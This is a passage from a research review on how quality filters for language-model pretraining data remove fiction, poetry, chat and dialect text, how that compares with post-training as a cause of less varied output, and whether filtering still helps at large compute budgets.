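The two corpora differ only in the quality classifier, so this is direct evidence that such a filter can make a model worse at predicting some kinds of text. The model trained on educational text was much worse at predicting tweets, especially those in AAL, and clearly worse at Reddit posts. It was only slightly worse at books, which include nonfiction as well as novels, and much better at research papers. Penedo and colleagues deliberately kept test text that also appeared in the training corpora, so part of each difference may come from one model having been trained on some of the test pages.

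### Benchmarks give little reason to keep stories

In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 56.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a short passage. The model trained on random pages scored 57.5% and the DCLM model 59.0%. FineWeb-Edu's low score may have come from losing pages about home, hobbies and sport rather than from losing fiction. The researchers trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of genres and used the results to predict the best mixture for HellaSwag. That mixture had far more tutorials and more pages about home, hobbies and sport than the original corpus, but only half as much creative writing. FineWeb-Edu's filter had cut the share of pages about home and hobbies by half and the share about sport by four-fifths.

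The mixture predicted to be best for HellaSwag and MMLU together contained 0.3% creative writing, 0.1% transcripts and almost no user reviews. Training on it gave average accuracy three percentage points higher than training on random pages, a slightly larger gain than FineWeb-Edu's filter produced. Developers who tuned a corpus only to these scores would improve their results while removing nearly all its fiction.

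In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) compared the two filtered corpora while developing a small model at Hugging Face. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each corpus and from mixtures of both.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
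| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of academic knowledge, and the one trained on DCLM did better on tests about everyday situations. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute DCLM's advantage to its more diverse, conversational styles. That fits Wettig and colleagues' shares, but the corpora also differ in other ways. All six tests are multiple choice, so they do not show that the DCLM model would write better dialogue.

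The 60/40 mixture kept most of the advantages of both corpora, and a forum post could enter it by passing either filter. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes another small model, instead applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier to text that had already passed DCLM's filter. Stories and forum posts therefore had to pass both filters, which probably removed much of the informal writing that DCLM had kept.

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by register, the kind of language people use in a given situation, and trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each register. The model trained on lyrics and poems was among the worst on every benchmark. The one trained on narrative, mostly news and blogs, did well at reasoning about social situations but barely beat guessing on the harder ARC questions. Adding forum discussions and transcribed speech to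 a mixture of better-performing registers lowered the average score.

Lyrics and poems made up only about 20 billion tokens, so the model trained on them went through the same text about five times, but it scored badly even before the text began to repeat. Myntti and colleagues note that none of the tests measures poetic ability, and they don't conclude that models don't need it. No single register matched the average score of the full mixture, although some combinations beat it. This suggests that some variety in the corpus helps even on tests that don't involve writing stories.

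### A poem, a play and a chat log

Cleaning rules and deduplication had already reduced Wettig and colleagues' corpus from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion, so their genre shares can't show which genres those steps removed. The published rules of C4, MassiveWeb and FineWeb show how particular texts would fare, but not how many such texts each corpus lost.

Emily Dickinson's "Because I could not stop for Death" has 24 lines. In editions that keep her dashes, only one line, "And Immortality.", ends in a full stop. C4's punctuation rule would delete the other 23 lines, and its rule against short lines would delete that one. FineWeb's rule applies to whole pages and removes those where at most 12% of lines end in sentence-ending punctuation. A page containing only this poem would be excluded, because its figure is 4%. The same poem inside an essay could survive, because the essay's sentences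 would raise the percentage.

Repetition is a problem for other poems. A villanelle or a song with a repeated chorus can exceed MassiveWeb's limit on repeated lines. Six of a villanelle's 19 lines repeat earlier ones. FineWeb's limit is stricter, though Penedo and colleagues give two figures for it, 10% of a page's characters in their main text and 1% in an appendix. A 1% limit would exclude most short poems that repeat even one line.

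Whether a play passes these filters depends largely on its layout. Suppose two characters exchange 100 one-line speeches, with each speaker's name on a separate line above the speech. Of the script's 200 lines, 98 (49%) repeat a name that has already appeared, so MassiveWeb would exclude the page. C4 would delete every name for lack of a full stop, so readers could not tell who was speaking. It would also delete very short speeches such as "Who's there?", the first line of *Hamlet*. If the names were on the same lines as the speeches, few lines would be identical and the script would probably pass both filters.

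Filtering has caused a similar loss in real dialogue. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) removed speaker labels from transcripts of parents talking with young children and discarded every utterance of fewer than seven words. The length rule removes "Where's teddy?" and one-word answers, which are a large part of how small children talk.

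A chat log can break several filtering rules at once. People often leave out the full stop at the end of a message, so perhaps only four messages in a log of 40 end with punctuation. That is 10%, which is below FineWeb's minimum. If 30 of the messages are shorter than 30 characters, the log also breaks FineWeb's rule that less than 67% of lines can be that short. MassiveWeb requires at least 80% of words to contain a letter, and timestamps don't. If each line starts with a time such as 21:04, the log fails unless its lines average at least five words, counting the time and the sender's name.

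### Novels, swearing and sex

A chapter of ordinary prose passes these rules easily because its paragraphs are long and punctuated. A complete novel may be too long, since MassiveWeb excludes pages of more than 100,000 words. *Moby-Dick* has about twice that many. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) counts 283,267 tokens in the novel, excluding chapter headings.

Word lists are also harder on long texts, because one match excludes a page and a longer page has more chances of a match. Suppose that a novel of 80,000 words contains a listed word once every 10,000 words on average, scattered at random. The chance that a passage of n words has no match is about

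P(no match) = exp(−n / 10,000)

A 4,000-word chapter has a 67% chance of surviving the filter, while the whole novel on one page has a 0.03% chance. If a website published the novel as 20 separate chapters, about 13 would survive, and the filter would remove the ones with swearing or sex. Novelists tend to concentrate such words in particular scenes, so more chapters would survive than this calculation suggests.

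C4's blocklist includes "dick", so if the filter ignores capitalization, it would exclude *Moby-Dick* because of its title. This example is inferred from the rule, but it is consistent with the list's larger effect on the Pile, which includes many books. Quality classifiers can also remove sexual writing, but not consistently. Pages on adult topics made up 1.1% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus. FineWeb-Edu's filter reduced their share to almost nothing, while DCLM's raised it slightly, to 1.3%.

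Developers' choice of sources has also reduced the share of fiction. Freeburg reports that books made up about 15% of the Pile in 2020, 4.5% of the training text for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024. Dolma 3, a later version, has no separate source of books. Creative writing made up 1.9% of Wettig and colleagues' web corpus before quality filtering. At that share, a three-trillion-token web corpus would contain 57 billion tokens of creative writing, compared with the 6 billion tokens of books in Dolma. Most of the fiction in a corpus combining the two would come from the web, so the choice of quality filter would largely determine how much fiction the model is trained on.

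## Do models trained on filtered text write with less variety?

A model trained on less fiction and casual talk might write less varied stories and dialogue. A literature search found no experiment that tested this directly by pretraining matched models on filtered and unfiltered text and then measuring how varied their writing was. Indirect evidence suggests that post-training narrows a model's output a great deal. That evidence does not rule out a smaller effect from pretraining, which filtering could help cause.

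### The steps between a filter and a story

A filter affects an assistant's writing indirectly. It changes the corpus, which shapes the base model, and post-training and sampling settings then change the text a user gets. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter changes the corpus | Many measurements, for dialects, genres, topics and mentions of groups |
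| The corpus changes how well the base model predicts different kinds of text | Some matched comparisons, with worse predictions of tweets, forum posts and AAL |
| The corpus changes how varied the base model's writing is | No matched comparison found |
| Post-training changes how varied the writing is | Several comparisons of models at different stages |
| Sampling and prompts change how varied the writing is | Several experiments |

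The second step doesn't settle the third. A model that predicts forum posts badly may still write varied forum posts that are just unconvincing.

Filtering can reduce the number of stories in a corpus without making them less varied. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 stories, divided equally among 100 plots. A filter that deletes 90% of them at random leaves about ten stories with each plot, so the effective number of plots stays close to 100. A filter that keeps only the stories with one of ten favoured plots also deletes 90%, but the effective number falls to 10. A model trained on the remaining stories would probably repeat itself more only in the second case.

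Published genre shares can't show which case is closer to the truth. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found that narrative varies a lot even among pages with the same source, topic or format, so those labels are too coarse to capture it. It proposes, as future work, training models on controlled mixtures to link the narrative in a corpus to a model's storytelling ability.

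### What the closest experiments measured

Several teams have trained matched models on filtered and unfiltered text, but they measured outcomes other than variety. Longpre and colleagues tested how toxic their models' writing was and how well the models answered questions. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on either filtered or unfiltered Romanian web text, in equal amounts, and reported that filtering raised benchmark scores. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models by their loss.

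*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) concludes that quality and diversity often trade off in both training data and models' outputs, and describes the two trade-offs as analogous. That makes it plausible that models trained on less varied data write with less variety, but it isn't evidence that a pretraining filter causes the loss.

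### Training on simplified text

In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) deliberately made pretraining text less varied by changing its wording instead of removing pages. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 2 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, one paragraph at a time, with shorter sentences and more common words. If a rewrite was much too short or too long, they dropped that paragraph from both versions, so the two corpora matched paragraph for paragraph.

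The simplified corpus had 2.8 million different words, compared with 5.2 million in the original. The entropy of its word frequencies fell from 10.58 to 9.87 bits, so the effective number of equally common words dropped from about 1,530 to about 940.

Velasco and Roque trained models of six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million parameters, on each version. They fine-tuned the models on seven language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. At every size, the average scores of models trained on the two versions differed by less than one point. Without fine-tuning, the results were more mixed, as the accuracy figures for the two largest sizes show.

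| Test | 256 million, original | 256 million, simplified | 500 million, original | 500 million, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.1% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 34.0% |
| Entity tracking (following what happens to objects) | 29.7% | 22.6% | 20.8% | 22.1% |
| EWoK (basic world knowledge) | 56.2% | 55.1% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| BLiMP supplement (grammar) | 62.6% | 63.7% | 61.9% | 63.8% |
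| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 28.9% | 28.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

Training on simplified text lowered scores most on science questions and slightly raised them on grammar. Some of the drop may come from lost content, because the rewriting model sometimes left things out. In one published example, the simplified version omits that the writer was sitting in an office. The 500-million-parameter models did worse than the 256-million-parameter ones on several tests, probably because 2 billion tokens was too little text for them.

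Velasco and Roque did not measure the variety of the models' writing. They also did almost the reverse of pretraining filtering, since they simplified the language and kept nearly all the subjects, while a filter removes whole pages and leaves the rest unchanged. Both of their corpora came from FineWeb-Edu, so even the "original" text had already passed a strict quality filter.

### Sentence patterns learned in pretraining

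Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence that pretraining text shapes a model's style in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. They looked for "templates", sequences of parts of speech that recur across a model's outputs. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share almost no words, but both consist of an article, an adjective, a noun, a preposition, an article, an adjective and a noun.

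When OLMo-7B Instruct, an open assistant pretrained on Dolma, summarised film reviews, 97% of its summaries contained at least one template six words long, compared with 46% of the summaries people had written. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. The gap depended on the task. In summaries of medical evidence, which follow a formula anyway, 83% of the human texts contained a template, compared with 74% of OLMo's.

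To find where the templates came from, the researchers tagged 10 billion tokens of Dolma and listed the 50,000 most common six-word patterns. The list contained 75% of OLMo's templates, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. (The abstract gives slightly different figures and describes the second group as human-written text.) OLMo learned the templates early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, its perplexity was about 200 on text that matched a template and about 500 on other text.

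Most of these patterns therefore did not originate in post-training, though post-training may have made the model use them more often. The results are weaker evidence about filters, because Shaib and colleagues studied one corpus and did not compare it with a less filtered version. The most common sentence patterns in Dolma are probably common in most English text, so a model trained on unfiltered pages might have learned many of the same ones. A filter that favours encyclopedic prose could plausibly change which patterns are common, and tagging the same pages before and after filtering would test this.

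### How much post-training narrows the output

Post-training is the main rival explanation, and researchers can test it more easily because some developers release a model at every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3 that share a 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think version reasons before it answers and was trained on the reasoning of two larger models. The Instruct version answers directly and was trained on data from a broader set of sources. RL-Zero skips training on example answers and preferences, and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

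The researchers sampled 16 outputs for each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, code and stories, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
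| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct version started from the Think model after its first stage of training. Its broader examples restored some of the lost variety before preference training removed more. All three versions had the same pretraining, so filters can't explain why one kept 93% of the base model's variety and another kept 34%. The losses may be underestimates, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, which would probably have made its outputs more varied.

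In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones. After post-training, the figure fell to about 2.6. The stories became more alike even though their vocabulary became more varied over the same stages.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also compared the base model with human writing, which helps show how much of the difference pretraining might explain. They cut off short stories from *The New Yorker* partway through and had 32-billion-parameter OLMo models continue them. They then measured how far the subject shifted between each sentence and the next, and how uneven those shifts were. Human writers tend to stay with a subject for a while and then jump, while the models moved on in more even steps. The base model's continuations were 8.0% less uneven than the human ones. The gap grew to 15.1% after training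 on example answers and to 22.2% after preference training.

More than a third of the final gap was therefore already present in the base model. Filtering could explain some of that, but so could the sampling settings or the model's limits. This measure also describes the rhythm within a story, and a model could write many different stories with the same even rhythm. On a separate measure of style, the differences between continuations of literary and amateur stories were more than 90% below the human level by the end of post-training.

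### Lighthouses that the corpus doesn't explain

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) examined whether repeated details in stories come from a corpus with too little fiction. Four assistants from different developers wrote 20,000 stories from prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88% of the stories. More than half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

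They then searched for these words in novels and in the open training data of OLMo 3, which supplied one of the four assistants. The table shows how many times two of the words occur per million words.

| Text | "Elias" | "Lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by the four assistants | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Published novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining text | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |

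The words are about as rare in the fiction that remains after filtering as they are in novels, which suggests that filters did not cause the repetition by removing other stories. Only about 4% of the post-training stories contained any of the 11 words, but the share rose from 3.0% in the example answers to 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from stories with adult content or copyrighted characters and toward harmless ones. They did not sample stories from the base model, so they can't show at which stage lighthouses became so common.

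Some of the variety that assistants lose can be recovered. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) generated text by switching between a base model and its assistant. The base model mostly supplied words where many continuations were likely, and the assistant supplied the punctuation and the more predictable words. The researchers then fine-tuned the assistant on this text, with markers around the base model's contributions. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average distance between stories from 0.31 to 0.46 but lowered their relevance to the prompt from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. If a base model can supply the missing variety, the filters on its pretraining data can't have removed it.

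### Why it matters whether bad outputs count

As Shypula and colleagues found, post-training looks less harmful if only good outputs count. Their detailed results for programs show why. The team had each model write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, and calculated

useful variety = number of working programs that do different things / number of programs written

Here is an invented example for one task.

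| | Trained on example answers | Also trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 32 | 32 |
| Programs that work | 12 | 24 |
| Working programs that do different things | 10 | 15 |
| Useful variety | 31% | 47% |
| Different programs as a share of working ones | 83% | 63% |

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models produced more distinct working programs than models trained on example answers alone, even though their working programs duplicated each other more often. They measured duplication by comparing programs in pairs, because a larger set will contain more repeats just by chance. Preference training raised the number of working programs enough to outweigh the extra duplicates.

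Their creative writing test gave the same overall result, but it is less certain because a language model judged the stories' quality and similarity. Karouzos and colleagues also found a trade-off between quality and variety. Their post-trained models' stories were more alike, but a language model preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. On code and mathematics, part of the variety was lost because the models gave fewer wrong answers. On a test of following exact instructions, however, 83% of the fall in variety remained when the researchers counted only correct outputs.

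The same problem would affect a test of pretraining filters. A base model trained on spam and broken pages may produce output that looks varied because much of it is nonsense. Filtering could lower the overall variety of the model's output but increase the number of different stories worth reading. It could also reduce that number if the filter removed good fiction along with the spam.

### Why different assistants give similar answers

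If separate companies use similar filters, their models might resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for such similarity. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and drew 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. They used an embedding model to rate how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 is the highest. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when asked to advertise a phone case.

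Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but suggest shared data pipelines or training on other models' outputs. Filters are part of those pipelines, and developers who apply similar filters to Common Crawl may keep many of the same pages. But unfiltered corpora from Common Crawl would overlap too, and many companies use similar post-training methods. The study compared finished models that differ in all these ways at once, so it can't isolate the effect of filtering.

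Researchers also disagree about how strong the similarity is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request will always share a subject and often a format. They found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20–32% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after correcting for this overlap.

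The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two visible groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them, along with many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team collected metaphors from people, who may also often compare time to a river.

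Schaeffer and colleagues increased the measured variety by changing only the prompt. This matters for filtering because a prompt can only bring out ideas the model can already express. Karouzos and colleagues were less optimistic about fixing the problem after training, but they tested a different change. They made the Think model answer without reasoning first, and that did not restore its variety.

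### Adding fiction and new genres later

Training a model on more kinds of writing after pretraining can make its output more varied. In *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 50,000 examples of creative requests and answers in 13 genres, including rap, film scripts and game design. They fine-tuned models on different numbers of these genres and used the method from *NoveltyBench* to measure how many distinct answers the models gave.

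| Genres in the fine-tuning data | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | 3.87 | 3.93 | 4.26 | 4.56 | 4.81 |

The steady rise suggests that training on more genres helps. But the paper doesn't report whether the number of examples stayed the same as the number of genres grew, so part of the gain may come from training on more examples. The examples were also machine-written, with instructions to vary the requests in topic, tone and structure.

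Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, used human fiction and came closer to pretraining. They took the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and continued its pretraining on 18 million tokens of novels and stories. The result could no longer follow instructions well, so they added back part of what post-training had changed:

new weights = base weights after fiction + s × (assistant weights − original base weights)

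With s = 1 the model gets the whole post-training change, and with s = 0 it gets none. The new model used s = 0.6. Its stories covered more genres, tones and styles than the ordinary assistant's, and the average distance between stories rose from 0.125 to 0.174. Human stories for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297. But the share of stories that reached an ending fell from 73% to 11%. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded both quality and variety, raised that share to over 98% and the average distance to 0.226.

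Weaker post-training could account for some of the first gain, because the new model had extra fiction but also received only 60% of the post-training change. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos increased s, the stories became less varied again. A fair test of the fiction would compare this model with one that had the same s and no extra fiction.

Neither study can establish how pretraining filters affect variety. Both added a small amount of chosen text at the end of training, when it can have a large effect on a model's style. A filter removes text throughout pretraining, and a large corpus may still contain billions of tokens of the genre it targets. The studies show that added text can increase variety, which doesn't prove that filtering reduced it.

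### An experiment that could separate the causes

A good test would start with one pool of deduplicated web text that had not been filtered for quality or safety. Researchers would draw three samples with equal numbers of tokens from it: one at random, one using the filter, and one at random but with the same proportions of topics and formats as the filtered sample. Wettig and colleagues used samples of the third kind to separate the effect of a filter's mix of topics and formats from the effect of which pages it selects within them. Researchers would then pretrain the same model on each sample, preferably several times, because a small difference could be due to chance.

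They would then measure variety, give every model identical post-training, down to the order of the examples, and measure variety again. Base models follow instructions badly, so the test should use a task that both base and post-trained models can do, such as continuing the opening of a story. Human continuations would provide a baseline. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compares base and instruction-tuned models, uses prompts from an online writing forum that each have at least 50 stories written by people.

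To hold quality fixed, the researchers could sample from each model until they had 50 acceptable stories for a prompt, and then count the distinct ones. Readers who didn't know which model had written each story would judge whether it was acceptable. Using the same number for every model would keep the comparison fair, since larger sets contain more repeats. The researchers should also report how many attempts each model needed, and repeat the test at several temperatures.

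These invented counts show how the results could distinguish between explanations.

| Explanation | Base, random text | Base, filtered text | Assistant, random text | Assistant, filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering reduces variety, and the effect lasts | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Filtering reduces variety, but post-training hides the effect | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Filtering matters only once post-training begins | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
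| Only post-training reduces variety | 40 | 40 | 15 | 15 |

The second result would matter little to people who use assistants, but it would matter to anyone who builds on base models.

A well-funded university group could do the pretraining. *Spokes* (2026), which proposes a way to select varied pretraining text, trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and compared its method with random sampling and with a FineWeb-Edu quality filter. Its text came from corpora that had already been filtered, so the same set-up would test only the effect of the last filter. The first half of the experiment may not need new pretraining, because Penedo and colleagues and Wettig and colleagues have already trained matched pairs of base models on filtered and less filtered text. Someone with access to those models could have them continue a few hundred stories.

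## Does quality filtering still help when models and budgets are large?

Quality filters raise benchmark scores, but most of the evidence comes from experiments that had far more text available than compute to train on it. A developer training on 300 billion tokens, with trillions available, gains by choosing the best ones. With a much larger compute budget, the developer runs out of the best text and must either repeat it or loosen the filter. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes through DCLM's 3.8 trillion filtered tokens.

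### What repeated text is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared small models trained on repeated text with the same models trained on fresh text. They calculated

value of a repeated token = (fresh tokens that would give the same loss − unique tokens) / repeated tokens

If two passes through 10 billion tokens work as well as 19 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. In the experiments, each token repeated in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

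Larger models can repeat a fixed corpus fewer times before their loss starts to rise. With a billion unique tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after about 4 for one with 2 billion parameters. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that each further pass does more damage than the last. They reduced the damage by about 70% with strong weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small and so makes it less likely to fit quirks of the training text.

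Some developers accept this drawback. *Loop the Loopies!*, a July 2026 report on two models, describes training on four passes through 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text instead of one pass through a larger, lower-quality corpus.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested the alternative, a looser filter, in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They mixed unfiltered web text with selections made by the DCLM classifier. For the first 5 billion training tokens, a selection from the top 5% of documents gave the lowest loss on the classifier's own reference set. After that, a selection from the top 10% did better because the model repeated it less. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10% selection had reached a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%.

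### An early warning about strict filters

A filter can be too strict even when text is plentiful. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao applied a copy of GPT-3's filter at six levels of strictness, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of filtered text from each level, drawing on more raw text for the stricter filters to keep the training sets the same size.

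Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter tightened. On almost every task, a model trained on less heavily filtered data did best. The training sets were the same size, so a shortage of text can't explain the fall. Gao attributes it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise for it. The classifier gave higher scores to text that resembled pages linked from Reddit, and strict filtering selected for that resemblance more than for quality.

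Gao then checked which kinds of text the filter had removed. The share of documents resembling books stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear sooner. The filter therefore narrowed the corpus before the related test scores fell, so a developer watching only those scores would have noticed the loss late.

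The point at which a filter becomes too strict varies between classifiers, and relaxing DCLM's threshold beyond the top 10% brought no benefit.

### Training on everything

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto asked which version of a corpus gives the best model if computation is no obstacle. They could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's unfiltered pool and made five filtered versions of it.

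| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of several sizes on each version for many different lengths of time and tuned the weight decay. They mainly measured average loss on three held-out datasets: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (machine-written educational text).

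The unfiltered pool gave the worst results when little computation was used. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well on it as on the four more loosely filtered versions, and the trend suggested that longer training would not help. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss overall, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool.

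The DCLM version had only 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM tokens, about seven times its proper share. The unfiltered pool still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

### Shuffled words and random letters

Low-quality web pages may still contain useful information, so Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of much worse text. The first was nonsense words such as "hqovl" and "bwdws", drawn from an invented vocabulary of 10,000. The second was extra web pages with their words in random order.

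Both nonsense words and shuffled pages harmed the smallest model. As models grew, the harm from nonsense words shrank towards zero. Shuffled pages helped a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion training tokens, except when they outnumbered normal text by eight to one. Even in that case, the model's loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together. For example, shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" near each other.

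The shuffled text did make the model worse at predicting the first word of a document, because no earlier words indicated whether the document was shuffled.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad text in parts of the network that do not interfere with good text. They illustrate this with a simple linear model that can represent only r patterns. If the data contains more, the lowest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

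extra error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A small model has to give up some patterns, and junk can crowd out useful ones. Once r is large enough for all of them, the extra error is zero. The proof covers this simple model and not real language models, but it matches what the experiments found.

False statements are different, because a model can't separate them from true ones by style. A second piece of theory estimates when a filter would help with a factual question:

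gain = −ln(p + (1 − p) × k)

Here p is the share of relevant documents that give the right answer, and k is the share of wrong documents the filter keeps divided by the share of right ones it keeps. If p is 50%, a perfect filter lowers the loss by 0.69. If p is 95%, a perfect filter lowers it by only 0.05, and a strict filter that keeps 2% of the wrong documents and 1% of the right ones (k = 2) raises it by 0.05. A brief search of Common Crawl suggested that p is often high. Astronomy questions had an average of 2.03 documents supporting the right answer and 0.14 contradicting it. The search covered only a few academic subjects with rare keywords, so it is weak evidence about medical rumours or politics.

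### From 10 billion tokens to the whole web

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples, using only the RefinedWeb filter. The table shows how much training on the unfiltered text a 1-billion-parameter model needed to beat the best result from training on the filtered text. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Unfiltered sample | Passes needed | Training tokens |
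|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text did better on the smallest sample but showed no sign of ever doing so on the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes over the text, so a developer with more text has to increase model size as well as training time for unfiltered text to do better.

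From these results, Mohri and colleagues forecast that training on DCLM's whole pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb filtering at about 10³⁰ operations. They reached similar figures by assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool. This agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to, because the two assumptions imply very different models. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so 10³⁰ operations would mean about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes under the first assumption, and about 170 trillion parameters and 4 passes under the second.

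No developer is close to that budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, and that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* estimate of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The forecast budget is about a thousand times higher, and reaching it at that rate of growth would take a little over four years.

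The forecast also extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the researchers tested. A complete crawl contains many more duplicates than a small random sample, and newer crawls contain more machine-written text. RefinedWeb uses rules, not a quality classifier, so the forecast does not give the budget at which a strict classifier like DCLM's stops helping.

### When repeating filtered text wins

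Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Repetition over Diversity*. From the 496 million documents in the German part of FineWeb2, they selected those that were coherent, informative and educational, about 5% of the documents, or 28 billion tokens. They then compared training on several passes through this selection with training on a single pass through randomly chosen documents. The table shows average accuracy on six German benchmarks and, after training on example instructions, the share of answers that language-model judges marked correct.

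| Model and training | Random: accuracy | Filtered: accuracy | Random: correct answers | Filtered: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
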